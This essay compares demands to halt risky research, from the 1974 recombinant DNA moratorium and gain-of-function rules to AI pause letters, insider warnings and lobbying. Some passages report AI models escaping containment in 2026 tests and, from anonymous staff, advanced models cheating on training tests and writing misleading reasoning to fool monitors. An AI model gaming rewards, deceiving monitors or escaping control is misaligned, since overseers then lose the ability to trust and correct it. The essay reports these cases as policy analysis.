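Under most testing rules, a developer can go ahead with a model unless someone finds a danger, whereas licensing requires the developer to show that the model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to show that for a very capable model, so a strict licensing law might amount to a ban.

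Verification also gets harder toward the bottom of the table. An official can read a published safety plan, but enforcing a moratorium requires knowing what companies are doing inside their data centers. Most proposals therefore limit computing power, since the largest training runs need thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. If training efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a developer could stay under a fixed limit and still build a model that would once have needed eight times as much computing.

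The order in the table is rough, because a demand's scope and duration also matter. A few months' halt to two types of experiment may be much less of a burden than permanent licensing of a whole industry. A group of biologists asked for and got such a halt in 1974.

### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned Paul Berg at Stanford about Berg's planned experiment with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Pollack feared that the spliced genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories use everywhere and that also lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that he later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during the dispute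 that followed.

Berg postponed his experiment, but others went ahead with related work. By the summer of 1973 a team had given *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance. Worried colleagues wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice.

In July 1974, Berg, David Baltimore, Herbert Boyer and eight others published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The halt would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. For experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, the signers asked only for careful thought.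 They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume most of the work under strict rules. They kept the ban on the most worrying experiments and wanted researchers to use weakened strains of *E. coli* that would die outside the laboratory, according to Time's *Doomsday*. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, by then opposed such restrictions. He and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, warned that regulating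 risks nobody could measure might bring the police into the laboratory.

In mid-1976, the NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines, which matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out (P4). Riskier experiments also required bacteria that were less able to survive outside the lab. At the middle of three biological levels, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive there. The NIH funded most of this research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money, and it could amend them as evidence came in.

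The people who lived near the laboratories had not had a say. When Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, held televised hearings on it. On July 7, 1976, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended it by three months.

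A board of residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse, met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. The Cambridge City Manager (1976) had refused to fill the board with known supporters and opponents. It unanimously recommended letting the research continue under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council adopted that advice and voted down Vellucci's amendment to ban the work completely, as Dalton reported the next day in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

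Scientists feared that other towns would be less reasonable. Bob Neer, a resident quoted in Cambridge Day, says people took the researchers' own pause as an admission of guilt, since scientists would hardly accept limits on something harmless. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977. Biologists including Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter, lobbied hard against it, and the governor vetoed it.

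In Congress, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate recombinant DNA research, like the one that had regulated atomic energy. A milder House bill would have extended the NIH's rules to private laboratories for two years, according to Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*. Harvard lobbied for a clause that would override local rules, and dropped its support for the House bill when an amendment weakened the language on federal standards, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. In June 1977, 137 researchers signed a letter against Kennedy's bill at the Gordon Conference, the annual meeting that had raised the alarm in 1973. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* doubted that such pleas would have much influence on Congress.

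Kennedy put off action in September, and the legislation died in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen involved disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The NIH soon began to relax its guidelines because years of experiments had produced no disaster. It did not propose replacing them entirely until August 2026, when it put forward a policy covering all biohazards.

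### Why the 1974 request worked

The signers described the experiments precisely enough that any biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was covered. They were stopping their own work, so it was hard to accuse them of trying to hold back rivals. The halt had a plausible end, since a meeting within months would decide what came next. Most of the people affected worked at universities, depended on the same few funders and cared what the signers thought of them.

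The scientists at Asilomar may also have feared that Congress would write heavier rules if they wrote none. In *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, Rogers (2023), who covered the meeting as a journalist, recalls sensing this implicit fear.

Critics of Asilomar have objected mainly to what the scientists left out. Senator Kennedy complained that they were making public policy "in private". *A Controversy On Tape*, a recent history, says that scholars remember Asilomar for self-regulation and strategic secrecy, and Cambridge for public participation. "Secrecy" seems a strong word, since 16 journalists attended, but the public had no vote. The organizers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and the guidelines did not bind private companies.

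After hearing evidence for four months, the laypeople on the Cambridge board reached a conclusion close to the experts'. This weakens the usual excuse for leaving the public out, that frightened laypeople would ban everything. The board's approval may even have helped the industry, since about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city.

People obeyed the halt, but it was an easy test because it lasted about seven months, little money was at stake and the danger proved to be small. Even so, Fredrickson describes about five years of recriminations before scientists and the public made peace. In remarks to an interviewer in March 1977, reprinted by Distillations, Berg said that the halt had been right for its time and place, but that he didn't know whether he would do it again.

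### Pathogen research since 2014

In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories in the United States had accidents with anthrax and bird flu, and old vials of smallpox turned up in a storage room. Eighteen scientists and other experts calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group (2014) asked researchers to curtail experiments that create "potential pandemic pathogens", such as new flu strains that spread easily, until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. They suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point.

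A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that laboratories could do such research safely. Its members included Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose teams had made the bird flu that spread between ferrets. They argued that the benefits of research are often unexpected and take years to appear, so no risk-benefit calculation could be very accurate. They preferred to focus on well-run facilities and trained staff rather than limit the kinds of experiment. They also rejected the comparison with Asilomar, because rules already existed for dangerous pathogens in 2014 but not for recombinant DNA in 1974.

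So the people whose work would stop mostly opposed stopping it, though the two camps overlapped. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan signed both statements. In a comment in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), he and a colleague did not support a moratorium. They had signed the call for limits mainly because they wanted a discussion.

On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and announced a formal review of their risks and benefits. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. A health department panel weighed the risks and benefits of any proposal likely to produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen and advised the agency considering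 funding it. The panel met in private, so outsiders could not tell how well it did its job.

Covid-19 changed the politics because many people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2025, just as a broader review policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for possibly dangerous research and write a new policy. The NIH and other funders suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

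The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on July 20, 2026, bars federal money for research that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity and reviving an extinct one. A single independent board reviews borderline proposals and is supposed to answer within 90 days. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy doesn't specify any finding that would end the ban, but officials must review it at least every four years. Restricting private research that uses no federal money would require a law from Congress.

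Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who signed the 2014 call for limits, said the new policy was so uncertain in practice that it could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead, much as Scientists for Science had argued twelve years earlier.

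In 1974, a biologist could check her plans against two short descriptions. Under the 2026 policy, a biologist has to predict whether an experiment with almost any harmful organism might have grave consequences for society, and risks her career if she is wrong. The policy's defenders can answer that a short list soon goes out of date and that researchers have an incentive to read any list narrowly. But the tuberculosis projects suggest that vague rules, at least at first, stop a lot of work that few people fear. The scientists who campaigned in 2014 also could not control how politicians responded to their demand. They had asked for a pause pending an assessment, but twelve years later politicians adopted a prohibition that even Lipsitch found hard to welcome.

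### The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute has organized the two best-known demands to stop AI development. The first was the pause letter of March 2023.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
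| Who should stop it | AI companies, or governments if the companies did not act quickly | Unspecified |
| When work could resume | After at least six months | After broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| Some of the signers | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice |
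| Signatures | 31,810 | More than 134,000 |
| Result | No leading company paused in response | No ban in force |

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a "public and verifiable" pause that included all the important developers. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules. Meanwhile, developers would work with governments on regulators, audits, liability for harm and tracking large stocks of computing power. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited Asilomar as its precedent.

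The resemblance was limited. The 1974 signers were stopping their own experiments, while most of the 2023 signers wanted other people to stop theirs. Rogers notes that much of the new AI research takes place in private companies, which are harder to regulate than universities. No single funder could punish a company that carried on, and each company had reason to fear that a rival would use the six months to get ahead. The organizers replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That may have been true, but a company with a competitor a few weeks behind could still lose its lead.

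The request was also imprecise. OpenAI had not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could say exactly what counted as more powerful. The organizers suggested a threshold of computing power but gave no figure. The letter also didn't make the end of the pause depend on any result, so companies could have waited six months, agreed on nothing and resumed. The organizers conceded that the regulation they wanted would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would help create the political will for it.

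The pause letter's backers got attention, which was part of their aim. Within a week they were crediting the letter with adding momentum to calls for regulation, including one from UNESCO. The statement on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit followed later that year, but ChatGPT had alarmed people before the letter appeared, and it is hard to say how much the letter added. The letter also leaked early, and pranksters then added false names to the list of signatories. OpenAI did pause its most advanced training in September 2026, but that was three and a half years after the letter and came after its own models had escaped.

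The second demand, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, fixed the problem of the expiry date by calling for a prohibition that would last until two conditions were met (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, October 22, 2025). But it does not specify who would decide when they had been met. AI researchers are so divided that they might never reach the "broad scientific consensus" it requires. A government eager for growth could also appoint a friendly panel and declare that consensus had been reached.

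The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), presents the demand as a prohibition, but it quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an ally of the organizers, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The release also defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, whereas the introduction to the statement says "essentially all". An AI system might meet the first definition years before the second. Loose wording is workable in a petition, and it probably makes it easier for both Bannon and Rice to support this one. A law would have to be more precise, because regulators would need to recognize a superintelligence before anyone had built it. In practice they would need a substitute, such as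 a limit on computing power.

In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. The poll doesn't show that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded. People who didn't support unregulated development may want a race with modest rules, or may have no opinion. Still, 64% is a large majority, and a bill now in Congress would turn the idea into law.

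### Should advocates ask for little or for a lot?

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Taking control* (2025) that governments should forbid training above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, except at a single international laboratory. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier AI at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times as high, so Miotti's limit would stop every company now at the frontier. Below his limit, developers of potentially dangerous systems would have to give positive evidence of safety before going ahead. Governments would also practice shutting down AI systems in an emergency.

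He argues that milder rules, and above all the companies' voluntary safety policies, put the burden of proof on the wrong side. They let a company continue until a test finds a dangerous ability, but nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or reliable tests for them. If a test does find one, nobody knows a sure way to remove it. The companies also reserve the right to break their own policies if a rival seems reckless. If the harm is extinction, a test may find the danger too late. The best time to impose a strict limit is while only a few companies can afford frontier training, which may not last.

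This argument is strong for anyone who already thinks the danger is severe and close. It is much less persuasive to others, because the limit's drawbacks are certain while its benefit depends on a disputed probability. Miotti's proposal would also need every important government to take part, because research would otherwise move to the ones that refused.

The best argument for modest demands is that a government has to know what is happening before it can sensibly stop it. Officials who receive incident reports, know where the large computing clusters are and employ people who can test models will be better able to judge whether a halt is necessary, and to enforce one. If the fear proves mistaken, the country has lost little and can relax the rules, as the NIH did. A ban that fails in the legislature gives officials no new information or staff.

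Miotti partly agrees. If governments will not impose the cap at once, he wants them to at least build the institutions that could impose it later. AI company employees asked for something similar in July 2026. So the next law might look much the same for both camps, with computing power tracked and some outside testing.

Advocates still disagree about whether a modest law leads to a stronger one or replaces it. Recombinant DNA is a discouraging precedent for people who want a stronger law. The NIH's guidelines reassured enough people that Congress never passed a law, which did no great harm only because the experiments turned out to be fairly safe. Cambridge provides slight evidence the other way, since its council rejected a total ban and adopted rules stricter than the NIH's on the same night. The proposed ban may have made those rules look moderate, although the citizens' board had already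 recommended them.

The deeper disagreement is about whether there will be warning before irreversible harm. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, incidents and tests will reveal the danger, and a government with a conditional power to slow development can act in time. But if the first unmistakable sign is itself irreversible harm, only a halt beforehand would help. The escapes of 2026 fit either view. They gave a clear warning without killing anyone, but they also showed that a leading developer could not contain its own models during a test.

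## Warnings from the people who build the technology

Employees of frontier AI companies are valuable to a campaign because they know more than almost anyone outside about what the newest models can do and how well the safeguards work. They are also hard to dismiss as ignorant or hostile to technology, and an employer that needs them may give way when they object. By speaking out, they risk losing their jobs, their shares and their access to the information that made them worth listening to.

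### The Chicago scientists of 1945

By the spring of 1945, scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago had finished most of their share of the work, and some began to worry about how the government would use the bomb. Seven of them formed a committee under the physicist James Franck. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. It warned that within ten years other countries might have bombs that could each destroy more than ten square miles of a city, and that Americans would be especially exposed because they were crowded into a few big urban areas. It argued that the country's safety depended on an international agreement, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to reach one. The committee wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. In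 the report's preamble, the members claimed no special authority on national policy.

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12 to give it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town. Officials also had advice from a panel of senior project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, that recommended using the bomb against Japan, according to a textbook edition of the later petition.

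Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly. His first draft, dated July 3, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. He sent it to colleagues at other project sites with a cover letter arguing that scientists who kept quiet would have less excuse than Germans who had not protested against the Nazis. The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), was milder and had 69 other signers. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities. The signers warned that a country that set the precedent of using the bomb might open the door to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

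Szilard dated the petition July 17, the day after the first bomb test and less than three weeks before Hiroshima. He sent it through official channels, which led to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, who was among those keenest to stop the petition. Groves held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum. The FBI was already following Szilard, and on July 4 Groves had written to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask how to combat him, according to *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings*.

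The Chicago scientists knew a great deal about the bomb but had almost no leverage over its use. Secrecy rules kept them from appealing to the public, their superiors controlled the only route to the president, and by July a threat to stop work would have come too late. Truman might well have rejected the petition even if he had read it. But the Franck committee was right about the arms race, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Scientists from the project lobbied much more successfully after the war, when they could speak more freely.

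### Resignations from AI companies

Employees of AI companies can speak in public, although their employers have sometimes made it expensive. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after an outcry. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government in which workers at leading companies voiced serious worries about safety.

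Some insiders' warnings are easier to check than others. In October 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covered two former OpenAI researchers. Suchir Balaji alleged that the company had broken copyright law in training its models, which a court can decide. Miles Brundage, who had led a team working on policy for advanced AI, left without alleging a crime. Most people who resign over catastrophic risk are more like Brundage and offer a judgment about where the work is heading. California's SB 53 now protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to their managers or the authorities, but such a judgment may not be specific enough.

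Another wave of departures and warnings came in February 2026. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) found that the subject received almost no attention in Congress or the White House.

The reaction was very different in September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. He attributed the different reaction to Coxon's reach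 and the political moment. The models' escapes that summer had probably made people more receptive.

Coxon alleged less than many readers assumed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He told Axios, for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it would have to cut corners if the race went on. He left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have vested.

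Two Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed him without resigning. Hubinger, the head of alignment science, put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

Marks's remark suggests that people worry more as they learn more, but it could also reflect who joined Anthropic and when. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company devoted to safety, so it has attracted people who were already worried, and the earliest of them are now senior. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask employees what they believed before they joined and what changed their minds.

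### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

In July, more than a thousand AI employees had already asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They added that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together.

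The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development later, not for a slowdown now, so someone who thought current progress perfectly safe could still sign. Some news coverage missed the distinction. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story published by ABC7 Los Angeles, opened by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Stan (2026) correctly explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter was "not a call to stop".

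The signers caused part of the confusion. Dozens added personal comments, some of which went well beyond the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people had to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, July 28. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed it, later put the total at about 1,337. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not reply in time for CNN's story.

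Those who signed Szilard's petition were defying the head of their project, whereas an Anthropic employee who signed the letter in July was agreeing with the chief executive. That made signing safe, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much people would give up for the cause. It is better evidence of how many agree, though it leaves out those who saw the letter and declined to sign. The executives' support also made it harder for officials to treat the letter as a complaint from a disgruntled minority.

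The request for government help follows from the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the companies. Two companies might both rather slow down together than race, but if one slows down alone, the other takes its customers and its lead, so each keeps racing whatever it expects the other to do. A promise doesn't help much unless each can check that the other is keeping it. The signers did not specify which tools they had in mind or who would decide when to use them.

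Critics who wanted more disliked that caution. The journalist Garrison Lovely titled his response "We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence". A columnist for Deseret News (2026) admired the signers' comments but wrote that none of the earlier appeals had "made the slightest difference". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request and would have gone somewhat further. He thought even people who rejected it should notice how many employees expected automated research to speed up soon and were frightened of the result.

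In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Schulman had wanted something similar, but companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk antitrust claims, and subscribers brought one that same month. A government can give companies legal permission to cooperate, so employees have a practical reason to lobby it as well as their employers.

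### OpenAI's staff and a political donation

Employees also influence what their bosses do in politics. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections. The group opposed many proposed AI regulations and wanted Congress to override state AI laws. It announced that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Brockman said he was acting as a private citizen, but some employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation.

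Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May 2026, at which employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. On June 1 OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The company also said it had given nothing to any super PAC. Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for employees that day.

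Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff on the company's Slack. He said he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them, and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of the message only at the end of September. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, notes that the second payment had not arrived in the first two quarters of the year.

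In July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favor tighter safety rules. The donation that Brockman withheld was more than a hundred times as large. If he withheld it because staff complained, the complaints changed the balance of money far more than the employees' donations did.

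They were probably part of the cause, since Brockman mentioned the effect on staff. But he never explained the decision publicly, and he had also faced months of bad press. The victory was also limited, because Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Critics doubt that OpenAI was ever as separate from the group as it claims. Transformer reported that one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say".

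OpenAI's leaders had good reason to take unhappy staff seriously. When the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and the board took him back. Fortune (2023) credited his return to the threat of a brain drain. Employee leverage does not necessarily favor caution, since here it was used against a board whose formal duty was to put the company's mission ahead of profit. A threat to leave is also less useful for stopping a whole industry, because the next employer may be another frontier developer.

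### Fears about unreleased models

By November 2026, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

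Her sources gave technical reasons for the alarm. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes leave out their real reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies the monitors.

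Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another option was to keep the best models inside the company and sell only products made with them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could delay its releases. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

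Anonymous sources can speak more freely than named ones, but readers cannot tell how common their views are among thousands of staff. Companies also sometimes keep models unreleased for reasons other than alarm about what they can do. In August Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", which its staff used heavily. The company told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), that it routinely trained exploratory models it never meant to sell.

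Insiders who rely on private evidence ask for a lot of trust. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose friend at Anthropic expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months, partly because of information from inside the company. Patel thought that people who really believed this should publish the evidence. Publishing it might help competitors, but without it a senator has to choose between experts largely by whom she trusts.

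### Warning of a danger while building it

In 1945, the officials who ran the atomic bomb project tried to silence the people warning about the bomb. AI companies, by contrast, issue warnings about their own technology and ask for rules while they continue to build it. Critics offer several explanations for these warnings other than real fear.

One charge is regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry shapes rules for its own benefit. The charge holds only if the companies influence the rules, the rules help them against competitors, they support the rules for that reason, and the public ends up worse off.

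The companies do have influence. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, and *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) cites signs that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were setting up a body to regulate themselves. Some rules would favor them. Costly licenses for everyone would burden new firms most, and an agreed slowdown would tend to preserve the leaders' position. But SB 53 applies in full only to a handful of large developers, so if it gives anyone an advantage, it is their smaller rivals.

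Motive is harder to establish, because a company might support the same law out of fear or greed. A selfish motive also doesn't make a law bad. A restaurant chain with clean kitchens may support hygiene inspections because they will hurt dirtier competitors, and diners still benefit. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore most useful as a reason to examine particular clauses, such as those that determine who needs a license and who sits on the body that grants it.

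Other skeptics call the warnings marketing, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. A loose precedent dates from 2019, when, according to The Blaze, OpenAI called its model GPT-2 too risky to release because people could use it to mass-produce propaganda. Later models have far surpassed GPT-2, and the warning now looks premature, but that doesn't make it dishonest.

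The marketing charge holds only if the warnings attract more customers and investors than they scare away, and if the companies exaggerate on purpose. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers instead soften their language in the press and express more fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Losing his Anthropic shares makes him more believable, although he still owns shares in OpenAI, which would gain if fear helped sell AI. Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risk is weak evidence either way, because companies selling shares list every danger they can think of to avoid being sued.

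Wimbish and Dayen suggest that money could be the real reason for a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI spend enormous sums racing each other, and if they slowed down together, both could save money without losing their places. Wimbish and Dayen therefore describe the coordination that Amodei proposes among the biggest firms as a cartel, and would rather the government used existing laws.

An agreed slowdown probably would save the companies money, but a company that sincerely feared disaster would also want its rivals to slow down, so the proposal fits both explanations. How companies act when caution would hurt their business is better evidence. In early 2026 Anthropic refused Defense Department terms on safety grounds. The department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labeled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal of its own, according to Axios' *Safety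 guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over possible hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September 1 it was promising a broad release soon, with the strongest of those abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

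| Evidence to look for | If self-interest explains the warnings | If fear explains them | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules the companies support | Rules that burden rivals or replace stricter ones | Also rules that mainly bind themselves | Anthropic endorsed SB 53; OpenAI's president funded a group that wanted state laws overridden |
| What executives say in private | They are calmer than in public | They are at least as worried | Coxon reports more fear in private, but few internal records are public |
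| What they give up alone | Little, or only for a short time | Sales, time or market position | Anthropic lost military business; OpenAI delayed Astra by weeks |
| What evidence they release | Alarming claims that nobody can check | Results that outsiders can test | Both disclosed escapes; much of what is known about unreleased models comes from anonymous staff |

On this evidence, the charge that the warnings are marketing looks the weakest, at least when applied to researchers who quit or spend their own money on politics. The case against the companies' lobbying is stronger, particularly against OpenAI, which says it supports "thoughtful regulation" while its president paid for a campaign against much of it. Internal documents would be the best evidence of motive, and lawsuits or congressional subpoenas may eventually produce them.

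## Funding the work and placing people in government

Employees of AI companies have salaries and inside knowledge, but advocates outside the companies need funding and a way to reach officials. Over the past decade or so, a few wealthy donors have provided both. Their grants support research groups, which train young specialists. Fellowships then place some of the specialists with legislators and agencies, where officials come to rely on their advice.

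Funding placements in government works because officials rarely have experts of their own. A senator's technology aide may also cover trade and farming. If a donor pays the salary of a fellow in the office who has studied AI for three years, her memo may be the only one on AI that the senator reads. But the senator might have voted the same way without it, so donors seldom know what a grant achieved.

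### Legal limits on charities

Most US research groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to them from taxable income, and in return the charities must stay out of election campaigns and limit their lobbying. A charity can choose a sliding scale that caps its lobbying at 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in all. A charity that spends $10 million a year may spend $650,000 of it on lobbying, while one that spends $100 million may spend only $1 million. A charity can use at most a quarter of this allowance to urge the public to contact legislators.

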